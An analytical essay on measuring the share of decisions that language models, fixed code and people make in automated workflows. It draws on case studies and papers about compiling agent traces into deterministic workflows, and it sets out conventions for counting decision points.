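# Measuring the Share of Model Judgment in Automated Workflows

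## Workflows, traces and the three kinds of decision-maker

An automated workflow is a branching sequence of steps that software runs to do a recurring task, such as sorting invoices or answering routine support requests. Once language models could operate other software, many companies let a model choose what happened at each step, and some have since moved most of those choices into ordinary code. A language model, code or a person makes each decision in a workflow, and the share of model judgment is the fraction made by the model.

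Will Larson, who works at the credit-card company Imprint, described a small case in *Building an internal agent*, a series on the blog Irrational Exuberance. Engineers at Imprint request reviews by posting links to their pull requests (proposed code changes) in a chat channel. People often merged a pull request, which means accepting the change, without marking the message, so anyone skimming the channel could not tell which requests still needed attention. Larson gave a language model four steps to follow: read the last ten messages, pick out each one with exactly one pull-request link, check that pull request's status on GitHub, and add a "merged" emoji if somebody had merged or closed it.

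This worked, except that the model sometimes put the emoji on pull requests that nobody had merged, and colleagues then ignored them. Larson's team changed one setting in the workflow's configuration so that a Python script, rather than a model, was the coordinator. In his January 2026 digest, *Building internal agents*, Larson wrote that script-coordinated workflows "have always worked well for us". He published no error counts for either version, so the case is better evidence of what such a change looks like than of how much it helps.

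The script decides whether a message gets the emoji by fixed logic, meaning code or rules that give the same output for the same input and call no model while they run. If the status is "merged", the script always adds the emoji. Fixed logic can still be wrong. If a programmer gets the condition backwards, the script will mislabel every pull request, but it will do so consistently, and somebody will probably notice soon.

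Larson's first version settled the same question by model judgment, meaning that the outcome came from a model's inference at run time. Models ordinarily produce output by sampling from a probability distribution, so two identical messages can end in different actions. (To write that a model or a script "decides" is shorthand. Its output settles which of several possible outcomes follows.)

The third kind of decision-maker is a person, and Imprint has examples of this too. In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), Larson described how the company's agents can read its configuration values and propose new ones. An automated check screens each proposal, and then a person with the right role decides whether it takes effect. In the documentation for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building such systems, Microsoft tells developers to choose, for each step of a process, whether to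 let the model work out what to do, let code determine the outcome, or stop and wait for a person.

Some steps suit one decision-maker much better than another. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) sorts them by what correctness requires. Looping through a list, branching on a value and handling errors are correct only if the program follows the specification exactly. Summarizing a text or interpreting a vague request has no single right output and calls for judgment. Larson's chore consists almost entirely of loops and branches. A model running such a loop may repeat an item, skip one or stop early, and *LLM-as-Code* calls this a structural failure that better models won't fix, which seems too strong. Sampling can't guarantee correct execution, but most chores don't need a guarantee, and a more capable model may make the errors too rare to matter. Larson still thought a model with tools could in principle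 handle arbitrarily complex workflows, but he had come to think that software was cheaper and faster for some of them.

### Workflows, agents and tool calls

Larson called both versions workflows, but other writers reserve the word for the second, the Python script. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defined workflows as systems in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and agents as systems in which the models direct their own process and choose their own tools. Microsoft likewise says that the model determines an agent's steps as it goes, while a developer lays out a workflow's steps beforehand. Under both definitions, a system is an agent if a language model chooses the next step while the task is running. Larson's four-step prompt therefore produced an agent, though one with a narrow and repetitive job, while the Python script did not.

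Workflows and agents can contain each other. A workflow may hand one difficult step to an agent, and an agent may call an entire workflow as if it were a single function. Microsoft therefore describes a spectrum from agents that pick every step to pipelines with no model, and places most real applications somewhere in between. It advises developers who can write a function to handle a task to do that instead of using an agent (Microsoft). For applications in the middle of the spectrum, the labels "agent" and "workflow" give very little idea of how much the model decides, so its decisions have to be counted.

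Both agents and scripts reach the outside world through tool calls, which are requests from a workflow or agent to a function or an outside service, such as GitHub's status lookup. At Imprint, an ordinary program, which Larson calls the handler, manages the exchange. When an event triggers it, the handler loads the prompt for that event and a list of approved tools, and sends both to the model. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The handler, not the model, runs the tool, then passes the result back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools or the handler reaches a limit on tool use.

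Imprint's scripts can use the same tools as the model. A request to add an emoji therefore looks the same whether a model or a line of Python chose it, so a list of tool calls alone doesn't show which of them made each decision. One of the tools available to a script also starts a model, with its own prompt, to make one specific decision before control returns to the code. To the script, this is an ordinary tool call, but its result depends on a model's judgment.

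### What a trace looks like

Engineers look at a run's trace to find out what happened during the run. The trace is a record made up of nested, timed entries called spans, each covering one model call, tool call or whole agent run. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains that every span includes its trace's identifier, a start time and an end time. Every span except the outermost, called the root span, also includes the identifier of its parent span, which software uses to rebuild the nesting. Larson's team debugs its agents by opening the spans of a run that went wrong.

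Here is an invented trace for the pull-request agent, cut down to a single message. The names at the start of each line follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a standard still in development.

```
invoke_agent mark_merged     0.0–6.4 s
  chat                       0.0–2.1 s   requests get_status
  execute_tool get_status    2.1–2.5 s   returns "open"
  chat                       2.5–4.7 s   requests add_emoji
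  execute_tool add_emoji     4.7–5.0 s   succeeds
```

The first line is the root span, which covers the whole agent run, and the indented lines are its children. Each `chat` span is one call to the model, and each `execute_tool` span is the handler carrying out the model's request. (A final model call that requests no tool would fill the remaining time.) Larson did not report at which step his agent went wrong. In this sketch, both tools work correctly and the mistake is in the fourth line, where the model asks for the emoji even though GitHub returned "open".

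A trace of the script doing the same job would be shorter, with a root span, a status lookup, and an emoji call only where the emoji belonged. The script decides whether to add the emoji by checking if the status is "merged" or "closed". That check would probably not appear in the trace, because a line of code leaves no span unless an engineer adds one. A reader therefore has to infer the decisions from the calls the trace shows.

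### The quantity, and who asks for it

The model share is the number of decisions a model makes divided by the total number of decisions counted. A decision is a point where more than one outcome is possible and the outcome affects what happens next. Anyone who states a share also has to state the unit, because "half of decisions" could mean half of the branches in a workflow's design or half of the choices made in a month of runs. These two shares can differ a lot if some branches come up every minute and others once a year.

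Engineers ask what share of a workflow's decisions the model makes because model calls take time, cost money and can give different results on each run. Salesforce has said that in an earlier version of its agent product, Agentforce, even a simple conversation needed at least three rounds of model calls, and a task with several steps needed five or more. Many of those rounds made decisions that a condition in code could have made. An engineer who can see which decisions go to the model, and which of them need to, can rewrite the rest as code.

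Risk owners (the people inside an organisation who answer for a given risk) and auditors are concerned with oversight. They may have to show that a particular loan approval followed a particular procedure, and in Salesforce's view "the agent decided" will not satisfy a compliance review. Salesforce has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells a product that moves decisions from models into code, but the need seems real. Somebody who must answer for a refused loan has to know whether the refusal came from a rule, a model or a loan officer, because each calls for a different remedy: correcting the rule, restricting the model or talking to the officer.

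For that purpose, a record of the individual case is more useful than any percentage. The percentage is useful to people who oversee many workflows and want to know where models make most of the decisions, or whether that is changing. They are also the people most likely to overinterpret it.

### Share, number and influence

A fall in a company's model share does not imply that the model makes fewer decisions than before or that it has less influence on outcomes. Either may be true, and people tend to assume both when a company reports a fall.

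The model share can fall while the number of decisions the model makes rises. Suppose a support workflow makes 1,000 decisions a day, 600 of them by a model. Over the next year, engineers turn many of the model's decisions into code while the business grows, and the workflow now makes 3,000 decisions a day, 900 of them by the model. The model share has halved, from 60 to 30 percent, but the model makes 50 percent more decisions, each with its own chance of going wrong. The share can also rise without the model doing anything new, for example if the company deletes a few hundred rule-based checks.

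Something close to this happens in practice. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) reports that in a Microsoft network-operations system, the share of runs without any model rose from zero to about 45 percent while the volume of incidents roughly doubled. This implies that about as many runs used a model as before, though many of them used it for fewer steps. Imprint stopped using a model for the emoji chore, which lowered the model share of that small workflow, but the company's overall use of models rose enormously. By November 2026, Larson was merging 170 pull requests in seven days, 153 of them written on the company's cloud system for running agents.

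Influence is harder to define, but it is roughly how much outcomes would change if the model had produced something different. A model can make many decisions without having much influence. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that plays bargaining and persuasion games mostly by coded rules, with a language model as an additional judge. Early in development, the judge gave a valid answer on about one in eleven of the agent's actions, excluding messages, and all but one of those answers agreed with what the code had already chosen. Measured by who answered, the model's share of those actions would be about nine percent, even though removing it would have changed almost none of them.

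More often, the worry is that a count misses some of a model's influence. The emoji at Imprint was a trivial decision, one of ten or so in a run, but colleagues relied on it when they chose what to review. A tally would record each of their choices as a human decision, even though a wrong emoji had largely settled it beforehand. Models can shape each other's decisions in the same way, and a count that credits only the last model in the chain leaves out the earlier ones. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) followed 917 model outputs through the code of 40 agentic systems. About 48 percent directly steered which branch the program took or became something it executed. The figure rises to 54 percent when it includes outputs that reached such a point through another model.

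A model can also shape a workflow before it runs. When Larson's team replaces a prompt with a script, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can almost always do the rewriting in a single attempt. The finished script calls no model unless somebody wants it to, so its model share and the number of decisions a model makes in it are both zero. But a model may well have chosen the condition that the emoji now depends on, and that choice applies to every message the script handles, whereas the original agent chose afresh on every run. Imprint's engineers review the script's code before it goes into use, which gives a person one chance to catch a bad rule.

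## How model decisions are turned into fixed code, and how far this has gone

Larson's team moved the emoji chore into a script after people noticed the agent making mistakes. Malik describes a system at Microsoft Azure Networking that routinely makes this kind of change to workflows that already succeed. An agent works out how to handle a problem, and once it has handled that problem the same way often enough, code takes over some or all of the steps. The result is a compiled workflow, meaning one that software or engineers build from records of earlier agent runs, with code in place of steps the model used to decide.

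### From a recorded run to fixed logic

Malik's system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month in a large cloud network. When an incident matches no existing workflow, an agent investigates it. The agent can read data freely within a set scope, but it needs a person's approval before changing anything. The system records the whole run as a trace.

If the run resolves the incident, software extracts the successful path from the trace and turns it into a template. It lists the tool calls in order and identifies the conditions on which the agent branched and which calls depend on the results of others. It replaces details specific to the incident, such as device names and timestamps, with parameters. Wherever a person had to approve an action, it inserts an explicit approval step. An agent still leads any run that uses the template, but has the extracted steps as a starting point.

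After more runs, the software looks for steps that no longer need the agent's open-ended reasoning. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent always checks a connection's error count and always labels the fault "bad cable" when the count is high. A rule can now apply the label. If the agent also reads a technician's note and reasons about it differently each time but still reaches the same conclusion, a short, single-purpose prompt can replace that reasoning. Malik calls the result a hybrid workflow, in which code fixes the order of the steps and the model only interprets, classifies or summarizes.

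By default, a workflow becomes a hybrid once it has at least ten successful runs and at least 90 percent of its runs follow the same sequence of actions. It must also have no safety violations and no recent case of a person overriding the agent, and the new version must pass tests that software generates from the successful traces.

The next promotion removes the model altogether. The workflow must have completed at least 50 successful hybrid runs in which the model's classifications were at least 99 percent consistent, have a rule that covers every input variation seen so far, and pass a full set of tests with the model switched off. A person then reviews the code. Malik calls the finished workflow deterministic because it consists entirely of fixed logic.

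Ten runs provide little evidence. A workflow that fails one time in five still has about an 11 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and a platform that tries hundreds of workflows will promote some weak ones. The second threshold is much stricter. With one classification per run, a single disagreement in 50 runs would bring consistency down to 98 percent. But neither threshold measures how a workflow will handle inputs it hasn't yet seen, and Malik accepts that the system can promote a workflow too early after seeing too few cases.

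For that reason, promotion is reversible. If a workflow fails, breaks a safety rule or stops passing its tests, the system automatically demotes it to a version that relies more on the model. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the code that read the output failed. The system demoted the workflow to a hybrid, in which the model read the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

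The firmware change was an easy case because the code visibly failed. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the code might have read the wrong one without failing, and only a test that covered the swap would have triggered a demotion. An agent could also miss the swap, but it would have the column headings in its input on every run.

### Eight months of production figures

At launch, agents led essentially every run. Eight months later, 45 percent of runs no longer used a model, about 30 percent were hybrid, and 25 percent were still agent-led. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70 percent, so even with twice as many incidents, total spending on agents must have fallen by around 40 percent or more. Malik also reports that the system resolves over 90 percent of common incident categories on its own and that fewer than 5 percent of its repairs were unwarranted.

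The change in the mix of runs is large enough to explain the whole fall in cost. Malik puts an agent-led run at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), a hybrid run at 1,000 to 5,000 and a deterministic run at zero. At the midpoints of these ranges, the average run would fall 72 percent, from 30,000 tokens to 8,400. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining tokens would come from the quarter of runs that agents still lead. Converting more hybrid runs would therefore save very little, and most of the remaining savings are in the incidents that are hardest to convert.

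This is one organization's account of its own system, and Malik says that others should work out their own thresholds and ratios. The organization did not keep a random set of incidents on the old agent as a control during the eight months, and the models, their prices and the kinds of incident may all have changed in that time. Network faults also recur often, which suits the method.

The 45 percent is also a share of runs. A hybrid run counts the same whether the model makes one classification or six, so the figures don't measure the share of decisions the model makes, though that share has almost certainly fallen.

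### A comparison on simulated apps

In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison missing from Malik's account, but on a much smaller scale and with simulated users. They used AppWorld, a test environment with working imitations of nine everyday apps and invented data for about a hundred people. They chose three kinds of task: following every artist in a genre who has a minimum number of followers, moving one phone alarm and switching off the rest, and removing songs released before or after a given year.

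An agent first solved 46 instances of these tasks. A second agent, the compiler, running on the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then read the traces and wrote one workflow per family, made up of code, choices from a fixed list and, where necessary, free text from a model. The compiler got no other description of the tasks. The researchers then ran the original agent and the finished workflows on 30 new instances, ten from each family.

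| Task | Solved by agent | Solved by workflow | Model calls per run, agent | Model calls per run, workflow | Runs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow artists | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9.3 | 1 | 50 |
| Move an alarm | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7.7 | 2 | 41 |
| Remove songs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 13.3 | 0 | 31 |

The workflows solved all 30 instances and the agent solved 29. In the one it missed, the agent set the alarms correctly but then returned a time, although the task expected no answer. One failure in 30 is no evidence that the workflows are more accurate, and García-Carrasco and colleagues don't claim that they are. However, the median run was 98 times cheaper as a workflow and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46.

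Most of the saving came from removing the agent's loop, in which the model rereads its instructions and everything that has happened so far before each step. The agent took in about 90,000 tokens per run and the workflows about 450. Giving the workflows' few remaining decisions to the large model instead of a small specialized one raised the cost per run sevenfold, but this was still a twentieth of the agent's cost.

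The table also gives some idea of which decisions are hard to turn into fixed code. A request to remove songs released "before 2021" contains the year and the comparison, which are all the code needs. The artist request names a genre, which the workflow has to match to the genres that exist in the app. The alarm workflow uses the model to work out which alarm the user means and whether to move it earlier or later. In each case, the model connects the user's words to something the software can act on, and code handles everything after that.

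The break-even number of runs is the cost of the traces and the compilation divided by the saving on each run. For the song task that is $0.126 divided by $0.0041, or about 31 runs. This leaves out the cost of people's time. Malik's process requires someone to review the workflow before the final promotion. If that review takes $50 worth of time, it takes roughly another 19,000 runs to recover the cost, because the average saving across the three families is about a quarter of a cent per run. With more expensive models, it would take fewer runs. But for many small chores, conversion is probably worth doing only for speed and consistency, if at all.

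The new instances had different users, databases and dates, but every wording of the request had already appeared in at least one trace. The main comparison therefore did not test unfamiliar phrasing, which tends to break code that parses sentences. In a separate test with only one trace per family, the artist workflow still solved all ten instances, but the alarm workflow solved four and the song workflow two, because the compiler had fitted the code to the wording and details of that one example. With three traces per family, each workflow solved all ten.

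In a side experiment, the researchers compiled each family three times from the same traces. All nine workflows solved every instance, but they didn't divide the work between code and model in the same way. The song workflow in the table makes no model calls, whereas the other two versions use a model to interpret the comparison in the request. This is the most awkward result for anyone measuring model share, because the same task can have a share of zero or above zero depending on the compilation, even when the traces and success rate are identical.

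### What each system leaves to a model

Other groups have built similar systems. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) and *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) also start from recorded runs. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model generates code from a written specification, so there may never have been an agent to replace. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) starts with procedures that human experts already follow and turns those into code.

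| System | Starting point | Becomes fixed logic | Stays with a model | Model calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | Several traces of one task | Tool calls, calculations, branching | Matching a request to listed options | 0 to 2 |
| TraceCompiler, El Yadouni and Li | A group of similar traces | Steps whose inputs have a known source | Choices that the traces don't explain | 1 decision left in its one finished workflow |
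| FlashScript, Sabouri and colleagues | One trace and a template of the request | Actions, calculations, judgments that fit a rule | Unfamiliar inputs, wording of replies | 1.5 on average |
| Compiled AI, Trooskens and colleagues | A written specification | Order of steps, branching, error handling | Reading messy text | None for structured requests, one per extraction step for invoices |
| Blueprint First, Qiu and colleagues | Experts' procedures | The whole path and its safety checks | Explaining causes, suggesting fixes | 2 in each production workflow |

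TraceCompiler is the most cautious of these. Agents often make calls in an order that doesn't matter, so El Yadouni and Li treat one call as depending on another only if it uses a value that nothing else could have supplied. They applied this to three recorded requests for money on Venmo, a payment app, and cut 34 tool calls to 11. The agent was looking up documentation in roughly half of the original calls. The reduction is in tool calls, not model decisions, so it mostly measures how much wasted effort the system removed.

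One decision stayed with the model. In two of the traces the agent found the recipient in the user's Venmo friends, and in the third it used the phone's contacts, but nothing in the traces showed why. El Yadouni and Li didn't want code guessing whom to ask for money. For a test, they built the workflow from two of the traces at a time and ran it on the third, and it passed 15 of 21 checks. Six failures came from one instance in which the workflow had never seen the contacts route, and there it stopped without sending a request. (For this test they replaced the model's remaining decision with handwritten rules, so the score doesn't belong to the compiled workflow alone.)

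In El Yadouni and Li's second case, which involved a to-do list and a Spotify playlist, the system refused to produce a workflow because the traces did not record whether the agent had added or removed songs. They do not claim a net saving because they did not measure the cost of compiling.

They also point out that a trace shows which path the agent took but not which other paths would have worked. This limits every system that learns from traces, and FlashScript encountered a version of this problem. One task asked for a comparison of percentage growth, but in the recorded run the agent compared totals. Both methods gave the same answer on that example, so the run passed. Written instructions based on the run repeated the error, and an agent that followed them did worse on that task than an agent with no instructions. FlashScript's planning step caught the error before it reached the code.

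Sabouri and colleagues tested their programs on 120 data-analysis tasks built from 12 templates. The programs were right on every run, while an agent with written instructions was right 97 percent of the time and used about 70 times as many input tokens. When the researchers put ten requests into a single prompt, the agent usually got at least one wrong, and the programs still made no mistakes. When the coding model wrote programs from only a recorded run, they failed on new instances, much as García-Carrasco and colleagues found with single traces, but they worked when the model was also given the template.

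The programs use a model at the start to interpret an unfamiliar input and at the end to phrase a reply. Every judgment in between became a rule, but the tasks had definite answers, such as whether a number had crossed a threshold. Sabouri and colleagues introduce their method with a harder example, deciding which rental listings are scams, and they acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few decisions like it. A rule could flag any listing that asks for money before a viewing, but it might not catch next year's scams.

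Compiled AI has the clearest evidence of what happens when conversion goes too far. On 400 structured requests that required choosing a function and filling in its inputs, the generated code was right 96 percent of the time with no model calls. After about 17 requests, it had saved as many tokens as it took to generate. A second test used 5,680 invoices, with poor scans and hundreds of layouts. Code that relied only on text patterns extracted 20.3 percent of the key fields correctly, and about 10 percent of customer names. When the code called a model for each extraction, accuracy rose to 80.0 percent, the same as giving the whole job to a model.

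Their health insurance example has the same division of labor. A model reads a patient's notes and extracts facts such as a diabetes diagnosis or a body mass index, and a few lines of code use those facts to approve or deny the drug. The coverage decision would be classified as fixed logic under any count, but if the model misreads the diagnosis, the code will reach the wrong decision. The code sends implausible blood-sugar readings to a person, which helps with absurd errors but not believable ones.

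Alibaba converted model decisions into fixed code at least as much to prevent particular actions as to save money. One workflow that Qiu and colleagues describe diagnoses Java programs that run out of memory. One step captures the contents of a server's memory, which briefly freezes the program, so it should not be done on a server that is still handling customers. That used to happen about six times a quarter. The new workflow blocks the step until the server is out of service, and the number fell to zero. A model explains the cause and suggests a fix, and a person reviews the draft. These before-and-after figures come from the company that built the system, but they are easy to believe because the mechanism is simple.

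People outside companies and laboratories are most likely to come across the 65 percent figure from *Is AI Doing Less & Less?* (Tunguz, 2026), a venture investor's account of automating his own work. Tunguz reports that six months after he gave every task to a model, 65 percent of the steps in his 14 workflows run as ordinary code. By his percentages, four of the workflows use no model, five use one only to extract or summarize, three mix code and model more evenly, and two are still fully agentic. He published no error rates or step counts.

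Tunguz counts steps, and many steps decide nothing. His sample workflow takes a company's web domain, looks it up in two databases, has a model write a summary, and saves the summary. Four of its five steps are code, but none of the four visibly chooses between alternatives. A count of steps gives the model 20 percent of that workflow, and a count of decisions might give it everything. His 65 percent is a fair description of how one enthusiastic user now builds things, and I would not expect it to match anybody else's number. <br>

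### Work that stays with agents

All of these systems depend on repetition. Malik expects less benefit where most incidents are one-offs, and in his system every new kind of incident still goes to an agent first. Trooskens and colleagues recommend agents whenever the workflow has to be discovered during the task. Qiu and colleagues tested their method on simulated science experiments. Both it and an ordinary agent failed on tasks such as growing plants and working out how traits are inherited, which require discoveries that can't be written into a fixed procedure in advance.

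Programming is the largest exception. Tunguz's two fully agentic workflows, transforming data and investigating errors, are mostly coding tasks, and he thinks the model needs freedom to explore in them. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents, and 18 of them used such agents in their own daily work. The paper also cites an Anthropic report that the company's coding agent had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. There is less reason to fix the agent's steps in advance, because programming tasks are seldom alike enough to share a script and tests can check the finished code however the agent arrived at it.

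If a company like Imprint measures only its established workflows, its model share falls, but the share may well rise if the company includes the coding agents.

### Whether better models take steps back

Tunguz ends his account by wondering whether this code is temporary, since a task that needed code six months ago might not need it with the next model. If so, decisions that were moved into code would eventually return to the model.

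The best documented case comes from an Anthropic engineer's post about agents that build entire applications. It describes changes to the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, manages what it can see and organizes its work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the harness had to clear the model's working memory at intervals and start a fresh agent, because the model began wrapping up early as it approached what it took to be its limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, and the engineer removed the resets. The harness also made the agent build one feature at a time. The engineer removed that requirement with Opus 4.6, and the model then worked coherently for over two hours, deciding how to divide the job itself.

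The engineer kept a separate planning agent, because the model built less ambitious applications without one, and a separate testing agent, because it still found missing features. An earlier attempt to remove most of the harness at once had made the results worse. This is one engineer's judgment of a few applications, from a company that sells the use of models, but the post details what was removed and what was kept, and it includes the failed attempt.

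Other, weaker evidence points the same way. One builder interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that safeguards designed for a weaker model had become "shackles" on a stronger one. In their survey of 80 practitioners, 68 percent thought it effective to separate lasting structure from structure that only makes up for a model's current weaknesses, though this doesn't show that they had removed any. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long programming tasks, ran models in two harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3 percent in one and 32.2 percent in the other, while weaker models' scores shifted by roughly 3 to 10 points. But both harnesses let the model choose its next step, so the comparison can't show how much fixed logic a strong model needs.

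Dai (2026), in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, read the code and revision history of three open-source harnesses. The developers of one, LangChain's deepagents, had dropped its standard written instructions and removed its planning component from the default setup. The developers of another, Pi, started with almost nothing and kept adding features, including code to store sessions and recover from crashes. Both cases fit a distinction made in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Parts of a harness that compensate for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve, but parts that organize the work or manage what the model sees may not depend on the model's strength.

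Compiled workflows mostly belong in neither group. Anthropic's harness imposed structure because the model couldn't do the job reliably without it, and a better model removes that reason. Malik's system turns a step into code because the model already handles it consistently, and the agent that García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced with workflows could solve 29 of the 30 test instances itself. A better model is no reason to undo those conversions. Cheaper models aren't obviously a reason either, because models also produce the traces and write the code. If all their prices fall by the same proportion, the number of runs needed to break even doesn't change.

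Code that someone wrote because the model kept making mistakes is more likely to become unnecessary as models improve. Larson's script was of this kind, and some of Tunguz's workflows probably are too, since his first versions were confident but not always accurate. Qiu and colleagues tested a coded procedure on travel planning. With Claude Sonnet 4, it satisfied every constraint in 35.6 percent of cases, against 18.0 percent for the best system that left planning to models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores were 40.0 and 35.0 percent, so changing the model closed most of the gap.

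None of these sources describes a team converting a recurring business workflow to code and later returning it to a model because the model had improved. The closest case is Malik's example of a workflow demoted after the firmware update, but a change in the network's equipment caused that demotion. Under Malik's rules, a new model would not trigger a demotion anyway, because a workflow's independence depends on its own record of successful runs, regardless of which model is available.

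## Deciding what counts as a decision and who made it

Malik counts runs, Tunguz counts steps, and García-Carrasco and colleagues count model calls. None of them counts decisions, so none of their figures is strictly a model share. To measure one, someone has to go through a workflow, mark each decision, and record whether a rule, a model or a person made it. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a decision and who made it, so a published share means little without the conventions used to settle both.

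### A test for a decision point

An engineer can treat a step as a decision point if it could have come out differently on some input that the workflow accepts, and if a different outcome would have changed something later, either inside the workflow or for the people who receive its results.

Saving a finished report fails the test because the step has only one intended outcome. If the disk is full, the decision is whether to retry or give up, and the error-handling code makes it. Choosing a label for a log entry that nobody reads also fails, since nothing depends on the label. Writing a summary that is sent to a customer passes because the customer reads it, even though the workflow may do the same thing next whatever the summary contains.

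The test does not depend on how hard or important a decision is. *How do you decide what stays in model reasoning vs deterministic workflow?*, an essay on OpenAI's developer forum, separates "high-value ifs", which call for judgment, from simple checks such as whether a file exists or an item is in stock. That distinction helps an engineer decide where to put a model, but a stock check that cancels an order still changes what follows. Leaving out the easy decisions would mostly remove decisions made by rules, which would raise the model share.

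Here is an invented workflow that pays a company's invoices, with eight decision points:

| Decision point | Possible outcomes | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. File type | PDF, scan or spreadsheet | Rule |
| 2. Field extraction | Supplier, invoice number, date and amount | Model |
| 3. Duplicate check | New or already received | Rule |
| 4. Expense category | One of a fixed list | Model |
| 5. Vendor matching | A supplier on file, or no match | Tool call labelled as a rule |
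| 6. Approval threshold | Over 1,000 and needs approval, or not | Rule |
| 7. Approval | Approve or reject | Person |
| 8. Pay or hold | Pay now or hold | Rule |

The file type determines which software opens the invoice. A model then reads the four fields, and code stops the process if the company already has an invoice with the same number and supplier. A model picks the expense category, and a tool looks for the supplier in the company's records. A person must approve any amount over 1,000. The last rule is to pay the invoice if it has a matching supplier and any approval it needs, and otherwise to hold it.

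The test doesn't determine how finely to divide a workflow. Extraction could fairly be counted as four decisions, because the model can get the date right and the amount wrong. It matters more that the division stays the same when engineers rearrange the software. If they later give each field its own model call, extraction should still count as one decision point, and if they ask for the fields and the expense category in a single call, extraction and categorization should still count as two.

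### Steps and model calls

Steps are a poor unit because engineers can divide the same work into any number of them. García-Carrasco and colleagues' three versions of the artist workflow did the same job in 20, 15 and 19 steps. If one step in each version used a model, the model's share of steps would range from 5 to nearly 7 percent, even though the model did the same work in each.

One model call can contain several decisions, so calls are an imperfect unit for counting them, though each call does at least mark a moment when a model produces something. *AgentPRO* (Ren and Wang, 2026) describes software that rearranges an agent's work to use fewer tokens. One of the paper's test tasks asks for a user's four most-played R&B songs across separate libraries of songs, albums and playlists. Ordinarily the model gets a separate request for each library and writes the code to page through it. The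 software combines the three requests into one, but the model still writes all three loops, and its code still reads every page of every library.

The median number of tokens for this part of the task fell from about 7,000 to 3,600, largely because the model no longer received the same instructions three times. The median number of calls for the whole task fell from 8.5 to 6. Anyone measuring the model's involvement by its calls would report a drop of almost 30 percent, although the model was deciding about as much as before.

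Calls fell again, to 5, when AgentPRO gave the model the names of six functions that had been useful in earlier runs. This time the model probably did decide less, because it had less to work out. Someone who only counted calls couldn't tell these two changes apart.

Sabouri and colleagues also combine questions that don't depend on each other. On tasks of ten requests, this reduced the average number of times a program consulted the model from 5.8 to 2.0.

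A workflow can also make more calls than decisions. If it asks a model the same question three times and takes the majority answer, it has made three calls and one decision. In their larger set of tasks, Ren and Wang removed 144 turns that only acknowledged a successful login.

A count of decisions also has to handle repeated tool calls, and it can follow a sensible rule from El Yadouni and Li. If an agent repeats a call with slightly altered inputs until it works, they treat the earlier attempts as noise and keep the last one. If the inputs differ systematically, such as one search for each song on a list, they keep every call.

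### Sorting steps by what they can produce

García-Carrasco and colleagues sort workflow steps into three types by the range of values each can produce. An EXECUTE step runs code. A DECIDE step must answer one bounded question with a label from a declared list, a value on a scale or the probability that a statement is true. A GENERATE step produces something open-ended, such as a paragraph or a name found in a letter.

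The type determines what software can check. The errors in the last column are invented, but each would pass the check beside it.

| Type | Run by | Checked against | Error that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXECUTE | Code | The system it changes | A payment that goes through, to the wrong supplier |
| DECIDE | A decision model | The declared options | "Travel" as the category for a box of paper |
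| GENERATE | A generative model | The required format | An amount of 900 where the invoice has 1,200 |

After an EXECUTE step, software can look at the bank account and confirm that the payment went out. For a DECIDE step, it can reject any label that isn't on the list, which catches invented categories but not badly chosen ones. The check is weakest for a GENERATE step, where software can confirm that an amount such as 900 is a number but not that it is the right amount.

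Whoever writes the list of options for a DECIDE step has already made part of the decision. A fixed list limits which answers the model can give, but does much less to limit its reasons for choosing one. In the forum essay's example, a recruiting agent's permitted reasons for rejection don't include a lack of education. The essay concludes that the agent can't reject anyone on that ground, but the model could still reject a candidate for lacking a degree and select "core skill gap" as the reason.

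A count of DECIDE steps can miss decisions made elsewhere in a workflow. The compiled song workflow has only EXECUTE steps, 13 in total, yet its code decides whether to remove each song. The DECIDE label also does not identify who made the decision. A large model, a small model or a person can answer the question in a DECIDE step, and García-Carrasco and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of who answers to the settings under which the workflow runs.

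They also forbid EXECUTE steps from calling a model, because such a call would be hidden inside ordinary code. For each EXECUTE step, the workflow's graph, its map of steps and branches, contains only the name of an operation and its inputs. At run time, the software finds the function with that name and runs it. If the function for an operation called `match_vendor` sends the supplier's name to a model, the graph still shows one EXECUTE step, and a count of DECIDE and GENERATE steps will miss the model call. The company running the workflow can also replace the function without changing the graph, so a correct count can later become wrong. How well the ban works therefore depends on how carefully the functions are reviewed.

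### Who picked the branch, and what it depended on

In the compiled alarm workflow, a model chooses a label for the alarm the user means, but the same step comes next whichever label it chooses. Code then compares the label with the alarms on the phone and picks the path. There is a case for attributing that decision to the model as well as to the code.

One way to assign a decision is to credit whatever picked the branch. But in García-Carrasco and colleagues' design, the software running the graph always selects the next step, even if it only looks up a model's answer in a table, so this rule, read literally, would never credit a model. It is more useful to credit the model when each of its answers leads directly to a separate branch, and to credit the code when the code first compares or combines the answers with something else.

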